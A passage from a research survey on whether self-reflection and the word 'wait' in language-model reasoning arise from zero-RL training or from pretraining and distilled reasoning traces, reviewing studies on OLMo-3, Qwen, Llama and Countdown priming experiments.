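Zero-RL almost never introduced the word "wait". The survey includes 18 runs that started from base models without it, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, although part of that gain comes from base models that handle the prompt badly. In 17 of the 18 runs, "wait" stayed below the threshold. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. In the runs that the team trained from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place either. The team excluded released models whose published accuracy it could not roughly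 reproduce. With those models included, "wait" stayed below the threshold in 22 of 23 runs.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models that developers trained this way from base models that didn't use "wait", 13 adopted the word, and the median for all 14 was 3.54 uses per 1,000 tokens. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was trained on answers from a later version of R1. It writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and more often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps", which suggests that a model learns whichever openers are common in its training examples.

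The two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B score about the same on MATH500, but only the distilled one regularly writes "wait". High accuracy on these problems evidently doesn't depend on using that word.

In OLMo-3, the rate of the word "wait" rose a hundredfold during mid-training. The mid-training mix included thinking traces, which are the obvious source. The comparison is imperfect because the checkpoint from before mid-training solved almost none of the problems and may have written few real solutions in which "wait" could occur. Human annotators examined 27 occurrences from each stage and judged 2 from pretraining and 15 from mid-training to be reflective, so nearly half of the mid-training sample did not re-examine anything. Kou and colleagues call their evidence observational because it links the word to a stage of training, not to particular examples. Retraining OLMo-3 without the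 thinking traces would be a much stronger test of whether they caused the increase.

### The run that did produce it

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the exception among the 18 zero-RL runs. It uses "wait" mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The measured rate of "wait" is more than a hundred times higher than in the base model, but this ratio is unreliable because the base model wrote the word only once in 434,190 tokens.

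Kou and colleagues suspect that "wait" was latent in Qwen3-4B-Base. Qwen3's developers raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data in one stage of pretraining, but it is unclear from their report whether that data included reasoning traces. The training recipe was not enough by itself, since the same recipe left "wait" at 0.04 per 1,000 tokens in the larger Qwen3-14B. The base model was not enough by itself either. When the team applied its own GRPO recipe to Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03.

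The case shows that reward can make a word common even if the base model almost never samples it. In the other 17 runs, accuracy improved without "wait" becoming common, so either "wait" was not associated with correct answers or training improved accuracy in other ways first.

All 18 runs are much smaller than R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base did write "Wait, I'm overthinking" in one of Liu and colleagues' samples, so R1-Zero may be another case in which training made a word more frequent that the base model already used. The size of the increase is unknown because there is no rate for the base model.

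### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

Both released zero-RL recipes in the survey made "wait" more frequent where the base model already used it. In OLMo-3, the rate climbed from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to 17 at step 1,900, and ended near 12. On one problem that the base and final models both solved, the count rose from 10 to 36. The later uses include "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

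Reward doesn't automatically produce this growth. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The frequency of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting rate, while in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. When they added a small penalty, the result was inconclusive.

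The same recipe can remove the word completely. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", then applied GRPO. After 400 steps, the word did not occur once in three million tokens, although the team had predicted that training would amplify it. Accuracy had nearly doubled. The word also vanished from finished answers when the team raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. The lower limit had looked like a possible cause, because almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had run into it and received no reward, which favored shorter answers.

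A likely reason is that these "waits" opened sentences in short, correct solutions, so the model learned the word without learning to find errors after it. That left no useful behavior for the reward to preserve. The experiment doesn't test traces in which "wait" introduces a real correction, and those might give a different result.

### Human labels and automated judges

To measure whether revision itself became more common, which word counts can't show, Kou and colleagues defined a revision as a sentence that changes an earlier value, contradicts an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. Ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late stage of its zero-RL run. Two language models labeled the same sentences. The rates below are weighted because the sample deliberately included extra sentences with markers.

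| Who labeled the sentences | Revisions in the base model | Revisions late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

If Qwen2.5-7B had been the only judge, the team would have concluded that reinforcement learning halved the rate of revision, when the human labels show a large increase. Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes were concentrated in the base model's sentences. This was hard to detect from its agreement with the annotators on individual sentences, which was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, not far below gpt-oss-20b's 0.71.

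The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the human-labeled rate late in training is 4.4% to 36.0%, but the labels suggest that zero-RL made both the word and real revisions more common in OLMo-3. The audit is also relevant to *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where Zeng and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's labels. A judge that finds too many revisions in a base model would make any increase during training look smaller, so this error can't explain the rise they saw in Mistral-Small-24B.

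### Why earlier counts found reflection in Qwen2.5

Liu and colleagues found more reflection in Qwen2.5 than in any other family they tested, while Kou and colleagues later found that "wait" is almost absent from the output of the Qwen2.5 base models. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues did not include "wait" in their lists of phrases. They also used the better of two prompts for each model and counted questions, while Kou and colleagues generally used the prompt from each model's training recipe and counted occurrences per token.

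Temperature is a less likely explanation because the later survey's default for base models was 1.0, the top of the earlier range, where reflection should be easiest to find.

A small rate can look like zero simply because it is reported per 1,000 tokens. At 0.01 occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, about 0.6% of 600-token answers would contain the word, which happens to match the rate of spontaneous reflection in *From Emergence to Control*.

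More importantly, the word "wait" is not a reliable sign of reflection. The trained Mistral-Small-24B backtracks while hardly ever writing "wait", and the seeded Qwen2.5-Math model wrote "Wait," constantly but had little to correct. The survey therefore supports only the conclusion that zero-RL on models of this size rarely introduces the word "wait". It does not establish how often zero-RL introduces checking.

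### Base models that have already seen reasoning traces

Several recent base models write "wait" about as often as thinking models do. The rate is 4.95 per 1,000 tokens for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and 4.18 for SmolLM3-3B-Base, both of which had reasoning data in their pretraining mixtures. The rate ranges from 0.93 to 1.96 for the four Qwen3.5 base models in the survey and is below 0.01 for Qwen2.5.

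If a newer model reflects before reinforcement learning, that is therefore weak evidence that ordinary text teaches a model to reflect. The model may have learned from another model's reasoning traces, which would mean that its developers moved part of the reasoning training into pretraining. In that case, a zero-RL experiment that increases reflection shows how reward changes a behavior the model learned by imitation.

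Outsiders often can't tell which situation they are in. According to *Olmo 3*, the leading open research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had all used models with undisclosed pretraining and mid-training data. Such data can include the test problems, in which case a reward unrelated to correctness may work as well as one based on it. Partly for this reason, the developers released OLMo-3's data and a zero-RL version. Releasing the data lets outsiders see the confound but doesn't remove it, since OLMo-3's own mid-training data contains reasoning traces.

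The OLMo-2 checkpoints are better evidence about the effect of ordinary text because they predate mid-training. Shah and colleagues were surprised by how much explicit self-reflection they found in these models, which had learned from "organic web datasets". Models therefore seem to learn some ability to continue a correction from web text, but the habit of writing "wait" every few hundred tokens comes mainly from reasoning traces.

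### Zero-RL at a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang et al., July 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that reinforcement learning produces new reasoning behaviors. The paper reports zero-RL on Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. Accuracy on AIME 2026 reached 84.2% after the first round of reinforcement learning. The team then fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the trained model's correct solutions, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 92.5%.

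Tang and colleagues say that five behaviors emerged spontaneously:

- self-verification
- "parallel reasoning", in which the model tries several approaches and compares them
- organizing a solution into numbered steps
- humanlike remarks, such as "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here"
- "context anxiety", in which the model abandons a long derivation and guesses

Printed excerpts illustrate each behavior. In the self-verification example, the model finds the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank, compares its result with a standard formula and then rechecks its integral. The methods agree and the answer is right, so this is a real check. In the context anxiety example, the model is asked how many triangles appear in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. It decides to "make an educated guess" and wrongly answers 20. The correct number is 110, since any horizontal line and any vertical line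 form a triangle with the diagonal unless the two lines meet on it.

Excerpts can't show how common the behaviors are, or that they were missing before training. The team tracked reward, answer length and accuracy during training, and pass@1024 early on. It did not report how often the base model verifies a result, tries a second approach or writes "wait". Kou and colleagues also note that the paper gives no rate for "wait". The description of the base models doesn't make clear whether their pretraining data included reasoning traces.

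Parts of the paper better support the view that reasoning behaviors come from pretraining than the view that reinforcement learning creates them. Tang and colleagues explain that a base model rarely writes step-by-step derivations because the necessary tokens have very low probabilities, and they chose a training method that amplifies such tokens. They attribute the humanlike remarks to internet forums and raw human thinking in the pretraining data. They also argue that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts or proof techniques that pretraining left out.

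Their comparison with a smaller model is harder to dismiss. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family needed a hand-designed reward to structure and verify its solutions, while the trillion-parameter model did both without one. Greater scale may let reinforcement learning develop checking without such a reward. Alternatively, the larger base model may have checked its work more often even before reinforcement learning. Counting checks in a few thousand answers from each base model would help distinguish these explanations.

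## Whether reflection is well timed and whether it helps

Counts of reflection don't show whether a model checks its work in the right places, or whether checking leads to more correct answers. If thinking models are accurate because they reflect, a base model that reflects already has part of what makes them good at mathematics. But reflection may be mostly a habit that models pick up along with other improvements, in which case finding it in a base model is weak evidence of that model's ability.

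### Whether "wait" follows an error

Shah and colleagues tested OLMo-2 only with flawed solutions, while Kou and colleagues tested OLMo-3 with both flawed and correct ones. For each problem, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and the team recorded whether a revision marker such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of flawed versions followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct versions followed by one.

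A model that wrote "wait" after nearly every step would have a high hit rate without detecting anything. Kou and colleagues therefore used a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If a model writes "wait" equally often after errors and after correct steps, d′ is 0, no matter how often it writes the word overall.

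In the OLMo-3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. The z values of these rates are −0.073 and −0.845, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.77. The team also calculated c, the average of the two z values with its sign reversed. A lower c means that the model writes the marker more readily overall.

| Measure | OLMo-3 base | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
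| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a correct step | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′, "wait" alone | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| d′, any revision marker | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| c, "wait" alone | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| c, any revision marker | 0.11 | −0.24 |

The base model already placed "wait" much better than chance, and zero-RL improved the placement further. Use of the word rose by 26.6 percentage points after errors, but by only 5.5 points after correct steps. This contradicted the team's prediction that the word would lose its connection to errors as it became more common.

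Most uses of "wait" could still be false alarms, because correct steps usually far outnumber wrong ones. If one step in ten contained an error, about 21% of the base model's "waits" and about 24% of the trained model's would follow an error.

The test supports the view that reinforcement learning improves the timing of reflection. But good timing depends on noticing errors, so the higher d′ may also mean that the model got better at checking for them. OLMo-3 had seen thinking traces during mid-training, so the base model's score doesn't show what a model learns from ordinary text alone. The planted errors were all arithmetic, and they may be easier for a model to notice than its own errors.

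The improvement was also specific to zero-RL. In the OLMo-3 models first fine-tuned on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning raised d′ for any marker from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion.

Some unnecessary reflection may come from a wrong early guess about the answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that a thinking model guesses an answer as soon as it reads a question, often without writing the guess down, and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning contradicts that guess. If the guess is wrong, sound reasoning could therefore trigger needless checking.

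A physics study also bears on timing, but its starting model could already reflect. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using problems whose answers a program could check. Accuracy on new problems of the same difficulty rose from 39.4% to 54.1%, and on harder ones from 26.7% to 43.2%. They call the starting model a base model, but DeepSeek had distilled R1 into it, and its traces already contained frequent reflection and backtracking. Even if training moved this backtracking towards problems the model could solve, without adding to the total, that would show better timing in a thinking model, not what a base model can do.

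### What happens after the first answer

Thinking models often keep writing after they reach an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this extra text achieves. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight thinking models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of math problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate final answer, and people who checked 426 of these marks accepted 94%. The team counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

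More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most of the models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Both could already write long reasoning traces.

| Model | Gain in first-answer accuracy | Change in the gain from reflection |
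|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

Kang and colleagues' result shows that rechecking a finished answer adds little. It is weaker evidence that training improves something other than reflection, because their definition of reflection covers only what follows the first candidate answer. That leaves out a lot of what people usually mean by the word. If a model miscalculates a product but notices and fixes the mistake before reaching its first answer, they would credit the fix to the first try. More than half of the text in their traces comes before the first answer, and it can contain any number of such checks. Better checking at that stage could be one reason the first answers improved.

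The team then looked at why fine-tuning on reflective traces helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer solutions covered fewer problems. Models trained on solutions with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on solutions with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

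In another experiment, they varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction, from none to all. This made no consistent difference to accuracy. The rate at which the trained models followed a wrong candidate with a right one also stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, so the examples evidently did not teach these models to correct their answers.

Woodward and colleagues' fine-tuning results also make it hard to attribute accuracy gains to reflection in the training data. Traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised their physics model's accuracy to 58.4%. Shorter traces from gpt-oss-120B, which lacked frequent reflection, raised it to only 50.4%, but accuracy was even lower, at 47.3%, with the longest traces, from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The team suspects that the most effective traces were those closest to the way the model already wrote.

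A model sometimes derives a correct result, re-examines it and replaces it with a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls these cases "Oops Moments" and describes them in a model it trained from Qwen2.5-32B by zero-RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check", wrongly introduces a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs and answers 15. Kou and colleagues found "wait" almost absent from the released DAPO model trained from the same base, so this wording may be unusual, but other openers can have the same effect, such as "However, re-examining the problem" in Qwen Pilot's second example.

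Qwen Pilot calls the phenomenon prevalent. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues also found that the alternative solutions thinking models explore after their first one can be harmful. They suggest that errors accumulate as a trace gets longer.

Still, the final answers were more accurate than the first ones in all eight of Kang and colleagues' models, so corrections must have outnumbered Oops Moments. Kou and colleagues found that inserting "Wait," after a correct step rarely made OLMo-3 replace a right value with a wrong one.

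### Comparing answers with and without reflection

Another way to test whether reflection helps is to compare the accuracy of answers with and without it. Liu and colleagues did this for R1-Zero and found no advantage for reflective answers on nearly half the questions. Two larger studies in 2026 reached opposite results for mathematics.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO. The tasks were math problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a target car. They sampled more than a million answers from checkpoints throughout training and had GPT-4o identify those in which the model changed its strategy partway through. Only 6.31% contained such a shift.

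For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which accounts for most of the data, answers with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time and answers without one 16.44% of the time. This comparison is misleading. About 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. The results for each task are more informative:

| Task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
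|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.32% | about 0% | about 0% |

On crosswords, answers with a shift in strategy did better than answers without one, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the clue, and in another of the paper's analyses they did worse. On math, answers with a shift did worse by 18 points, which fell to 8 after controlling for the problem. Part of the original gap therefore arose because the model changed strategy more often on hard problems.

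Models may reflect mainly on attempts that are going badly, which could explain both the remaining gap and Liu and colleagues' result for R1-Zero. The prompts made this pattern likely here because they told the model to reconsider if a check failed.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found that shifts became neither more common nor more helpful during training. But the training itself achieved little, since the smallest model's math accuracy rose only from 31% to 35%. Their detector also seems to miss a lot of reflection. In DeepSeek-R1, it found shifts in at most 0.25% of answers according to the text of the paper and in 4.96% according to a table, and both figures are low for a model known for correcting itself.

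In Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, self-correction looks more useful. They had GPT-4o label nine behaviors in 15,282 answers from 15 models, some of them thinking models and the rest mostly ordinary instruction-following ones. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and about half could also interpret images. For each behavior, the team calculated its "lift":

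lift = accuracy when the behavior is present − accuracy when it is absent

Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their answers, and the comparison models did so in 3% to 15%. Among the text-only models, self-correction was associated with correct answers, with a lift of 12.4 points. Considering alternative hypotheses and expressing uncertainty were also much more common in thinking models, but the first had a lift of only 1 point and the second a lift of −13.9. Training had therefore also increased several behaviors that had little or no positive association with correct answers.

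Harder questions probably prompt more doubt, so the team also compared eight answers to each of 250 MATH500 questions. In the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, answers with self-correction were 27 points more accurate than answers to the same question without it. In the instruction-following version, the difference was 8 points. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy in the thinking version. If these figures reflect a real effect, reasoning training taught the model to correct itself more effectively as well as more often.

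These results may be biased because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled the behaviors. It may have been more likely to call a change a "correction" if the model ended up right. The problem is clearest for confidence calibration, which had one of the largest lifts. Answers with this label were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for answers without it, so the label may partly restate whether the answer was correct. The team's own check of 720 labels agreed with GPT-4o 95.1% of the time, which shows that the labels were reproducible but doesn't rule out this bias.

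The two studies also measured different things. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy, which often mean that the model is having difficulty. Nyandwi and colleagues counted any revision of an earlier step or claim, including small repairs that let the original approach succeed. The thinking models in the Nyandwi study were much better reasoners than a briefly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

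Despite these differences, both studies show that reflective text doesn't by itself mean a model is reasoning well. The findings of Kang and colleagues and Qwen Pilot support this, since reflection after a first answer usually confirms it and sometimes changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The same caution applies to reflective text from a base model.

### When reflection helps most

The strongest evidence that reflection helps comes from problems where the model's first attempt fails. Nyandwi and colleagues found that, among answers with at least one detected reasoning failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to end up correct. On MATH500, thinking models reached the correct answer in 40.8% of cases with a failure, compared with 17.8% for the other models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, thinking models did worse than the others, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

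These recovery rates measure more than correction. The list of failures includes "lucky guesses", which are correct answers with wrong reasoning and count as recoveries even if the model never noticed a mistake.

Kang and colleagues tested more directly whether reflection helps. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This reduced token use by 30% and average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The largest loss was on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the share of wrong answers. The detector may have caused some of the loss by stopping the model too early, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. Even so, the text after the first answer appears to improve accuracy more than its small share of corrections suggests.

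Thinking models do not seem to direct this effort where they need it most. In Kang and colleagues' data, the models produced more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones. The team trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether further reflection would help. When it predicted a benefit, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This reduced the average loss from 3.8 points to 2.9 and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

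An experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro shows the value of good timing more clearly. After the model's first attempt, they queried it again with an added instruction to reconsider. Math accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. If the model had drawn another answer at random, the two numbers should have been about equal, so the second attempt did better than chance. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of having another chance to finish the answer.

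The second attempt changed about 23% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 23% of the wrong ones. Accuracy improved because most of the first answers were wrong. At these rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would lose accuracy by reconsidering every answer, which may be why reflection looks more useful on hard problems. If this model had reconsidered only its wrong answers and corrected them at the same rate, it would have gained almost 16 points instead of about 8.

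## Reinforcement learning from models with and without the behaviors

To test whether reflection helps, researchers can add reflective behaviors to a base model that lacks them, apply reinforcement learning, and see whether the model improves more than it does without them. This is a better test than comparing answers with and without reflection, which can't settle the question. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with two small models and one game.

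### Two models and the game of Countdown

In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but usually takes several attempts, and a failed attempt is easy to recognize because its result differs from the target.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Training ran for 250 steps, with four answers to each of 256 puzzles per step. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, with a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting and no reward for reflection.

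Both models began with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

To find out why, the team had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the models' answers. In the puzzle above, they might look like this:

- **Verification:** the model works out that 30 + 4 − 3 is 31 and notes that this is not 32.
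- **Backtracking:** it gives up on that combination and tries another.
- **Subgoal setting:** it decides to make an 8 first.
- **Backward chaining:** it starts from the target, sees that 32 is 8 × 4, and looks for a way to get 8 from the other three numbers.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size and still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either throughout.

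Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. So a count of explicit verifications can fall while the model is still searching.

### Adding the behaviors before training

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these behaviors, so the comparison alone doesn't show what caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore "primed" the models by fine-tuning them briefly before reinforcement learning. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles using only certain behaviors, and fine-tuned separately on five sets of 1,000 solutions. One set used backtracking alone, three combined it with one other behavior, and one used all four behaviors.

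Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when primed with all four behaviors. For each intervention, the table lists the result and the alternative explanation tested.

| What Llama learned from before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown after it | Alternative explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% | |
| Traces with all four behaviors | As good as Qwen or better | Llama is unable to learn the game well |
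| Traces with the reasoning left empty | About 30–35% | Any fine-tuning on the puzzles helps |
| Filler as long as the real traces | About 30–35% | Longer answers are enough |
| Traces with the behaviors but wrong answers | Same as with correct answers | Llama learned correct solutions from Claude |
| Mathematics text rich in the behaviors | Comparable to Qwen | Priming works only with Countdown examples |
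| Mathematics text poor in the behaviors | Limited improvement | Any mathematics text in this format helps |

The controls with empty and filler reasoning are harsh because they train a model to write no reasoning at all. Empty traces even made Qwen stop exploring the behaviors it already had. A fairer control would be coherent reasoning that goes straight to the answer.

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such a control. The researchers had a search program write Countdown solutions that either went straight to the answer or took a set number of wrong turns, returning to the last good position after each one. They fine-tuned three models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Gandhi and colleagues, because the models were instruction-following versions, not base models, and the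 puzzles had four to six numbers.

| Wrong turns per trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |

Models trained on traces with one demonstration of backtracking each scored 21 to 31 points higher than models trained on direct solutions. A program wrote the traces, so this gain can't come from imitating a stronger language model, as it might have with Claude's traces. The results also support the idea that the starting behaviors matter more than the model family, since Qwen and Llama ended up almost equal when they learned from the same direct solutions.

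More backtracking didn't always help. Both Qwen models did worse after training on traces with three wrong turns than on traces with none. In ARC-1D, where the model has to infer a rule that transforms a row of cells, all three models did best after training on direct solutions. In Sudoku, the best results came from traces with five or ten wrong turns, but training was erratic. The smaller Qwen model solved 28.9% of the puzzles after training on traces with five wrong turns, but no puzzles after training on traces with one or ten.

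### What the wrong answers show

Gandhi and colleagues found that traces with wrong answers worked as well as traces with right ones, and they conclude that the presence of the behaviors matters more than correctness. This is true of the final answer, but a trace that reaches a wrong answer can still contain sound arithmetic and correctly reject several bad combinations. Llama could learn how to search from those steps.

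Cai and colleagues showed that reasoning in the right form is not enough for reinforcement learning to work. They shuffled their best backtracking traces so that each puzzle was paired with the reasoning for a different one. Reinforcement learning then barely improved the model trained on these traces. The model had learned to write well-formed traces that were unrelated to the puzzle, and reinforcement learning did not correct this.

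After priming with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, but subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. This fits the earlier account that reward spreads behaviors associated with success, and it may also explain why Kou and colleagues saw GRPO erase a "wait" that they had added by fine-tuning. However, subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the priming data paired it with backtracking alone, so whether a behavior survives also depends on which others are available. Because every priming set included backtracking, the results don't show whether verification would have been enough without it.

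### Supplying the behaviors through pretraining

Priming with Countdown solutions might only have taught Llama to play Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues looked for a more general source of the behaviors. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the behaviors and one from documents that barely did. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a passage of thinking and an answer.

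After continued pretraining on the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. After pretraining on the second set, it improved little, although the two sets had the same format and amount of text.

The rewriting makes this weaker evidence about ordinary web text than it seems. Qwen-2.5-32B's instructions required the rewritten thoughts in the first set to contain the behaviors, but had no such requirement for the control set. Llama therefore learned from synthetic, first-person reasoning by a larger Qwen model, which resembles the mid-training data of recent base models more than the original web pages.

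The experiments on Llama and Qwen show that the behaviors a model starts with strongly affect what reinforcement learning achieves on Countdown, and that some base models barely show these behaviors until training data supplies them. The claim that base models already reflect describes Qwen-2.5-3B well but Llama-3.2-3B poorly.

It is less clear what Llama was missing. A thousand examples are very few for teaching a new skill from scratch, and Llama could presumably already add numbers and see that 31 is not 32. Priming may mainly have taught it to make such comparisons regularly and to keep going after a failure. Shah and colleagues tested OLMo-2 by giving it a flawed solution followed by "Wait,". The same test could help show whether the unprimed Llama was unable to check and correct its work or just rarely did so.

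### Larger runs, other tasks and other explanations

Mistral-Small-24B improved in *SimpleRL-Zoo* despite starting with almost no verification or backtracking, so Gandhi and colleagues' claim that the behaviors are necessary for this kind of improvement is too strong as a general rule. The *SimpleRL-Zoo* experiment sampled eight times as many answers per training step as theirs, which gave rare behaviors more chances to earn a reward. Llama-3.2-3B might also have developed these behaviors in a longer or larger run.

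The behavior counts depend on GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and Kou and colleagues showed that an automated judge can get even the direction of a trend wrong. The main result is more reliable because it compares accuracies on Countdown, where a program can check answers exactly.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for Qwen-2.5-3B, whose accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps of PPO. They also compared priming models with reasoning written as a dialogue between several characters and as a monologue, using the same problems and correct answers for both. By step 150, Llama-3.2-3B had reached 40% after priming on dialogues and about 18% after priming on monologues. Qwen's scores at step 40 were 38% and 28%, respectively. Qwen without any priming eventually caught up with the version primed on dialogues.

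Kim and colleagues credit the conversational structure. But characters who question and contradict each other are also checking each other's work, so the result also fits Gandhi and colleagues' explanation. For a model that already has the behaviors, priming seems mainly to save time.

Results on mathematics problems suggest a different explanation for Llama's difficulties. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to the same two families at the same size. Qwen improved steadily. Llama typically began with a box for the final answer, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its accuracy rose little or even fell.

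The team then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training before reinforcement learning. High-quality mathematical web text helped a lot, but another mathematical collection, FineMath-4plus, made little difference and did not stop the repetition. Llama matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after a larger program of 220 billion tokens, the last 20 billion of which included worked reasoning.

Better text may have given Llama mathematical knowledge and a more coherent way of writing solutions, as well as reflective behaviors. Knowledge and coherence explain Llama's improvement on Countdown less well. Gandhi and colleagues used only 8.3 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the smaller mid-training run and too few to teach much mathematics. Their control set also had just as many tokens. Knowledge matters more on competition problems, so a lack of reflection is probably only part of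 what held Llama back there.

### Which pattern reward amplifies

The developers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 have not released their pretraining data, so outside researchers cannot trace these models' behaviors to particular documents. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The training mixtures included up to three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in two different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in ordinary language.

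The team trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked the format of each solution. In the main experiment, the model settled on a single format within its first pass through the questions, and accuracy rose fastest at the same time. Other mixtures also led to one dominant format, but which one was hard to predict:

| Model and data | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
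|---|---|---|
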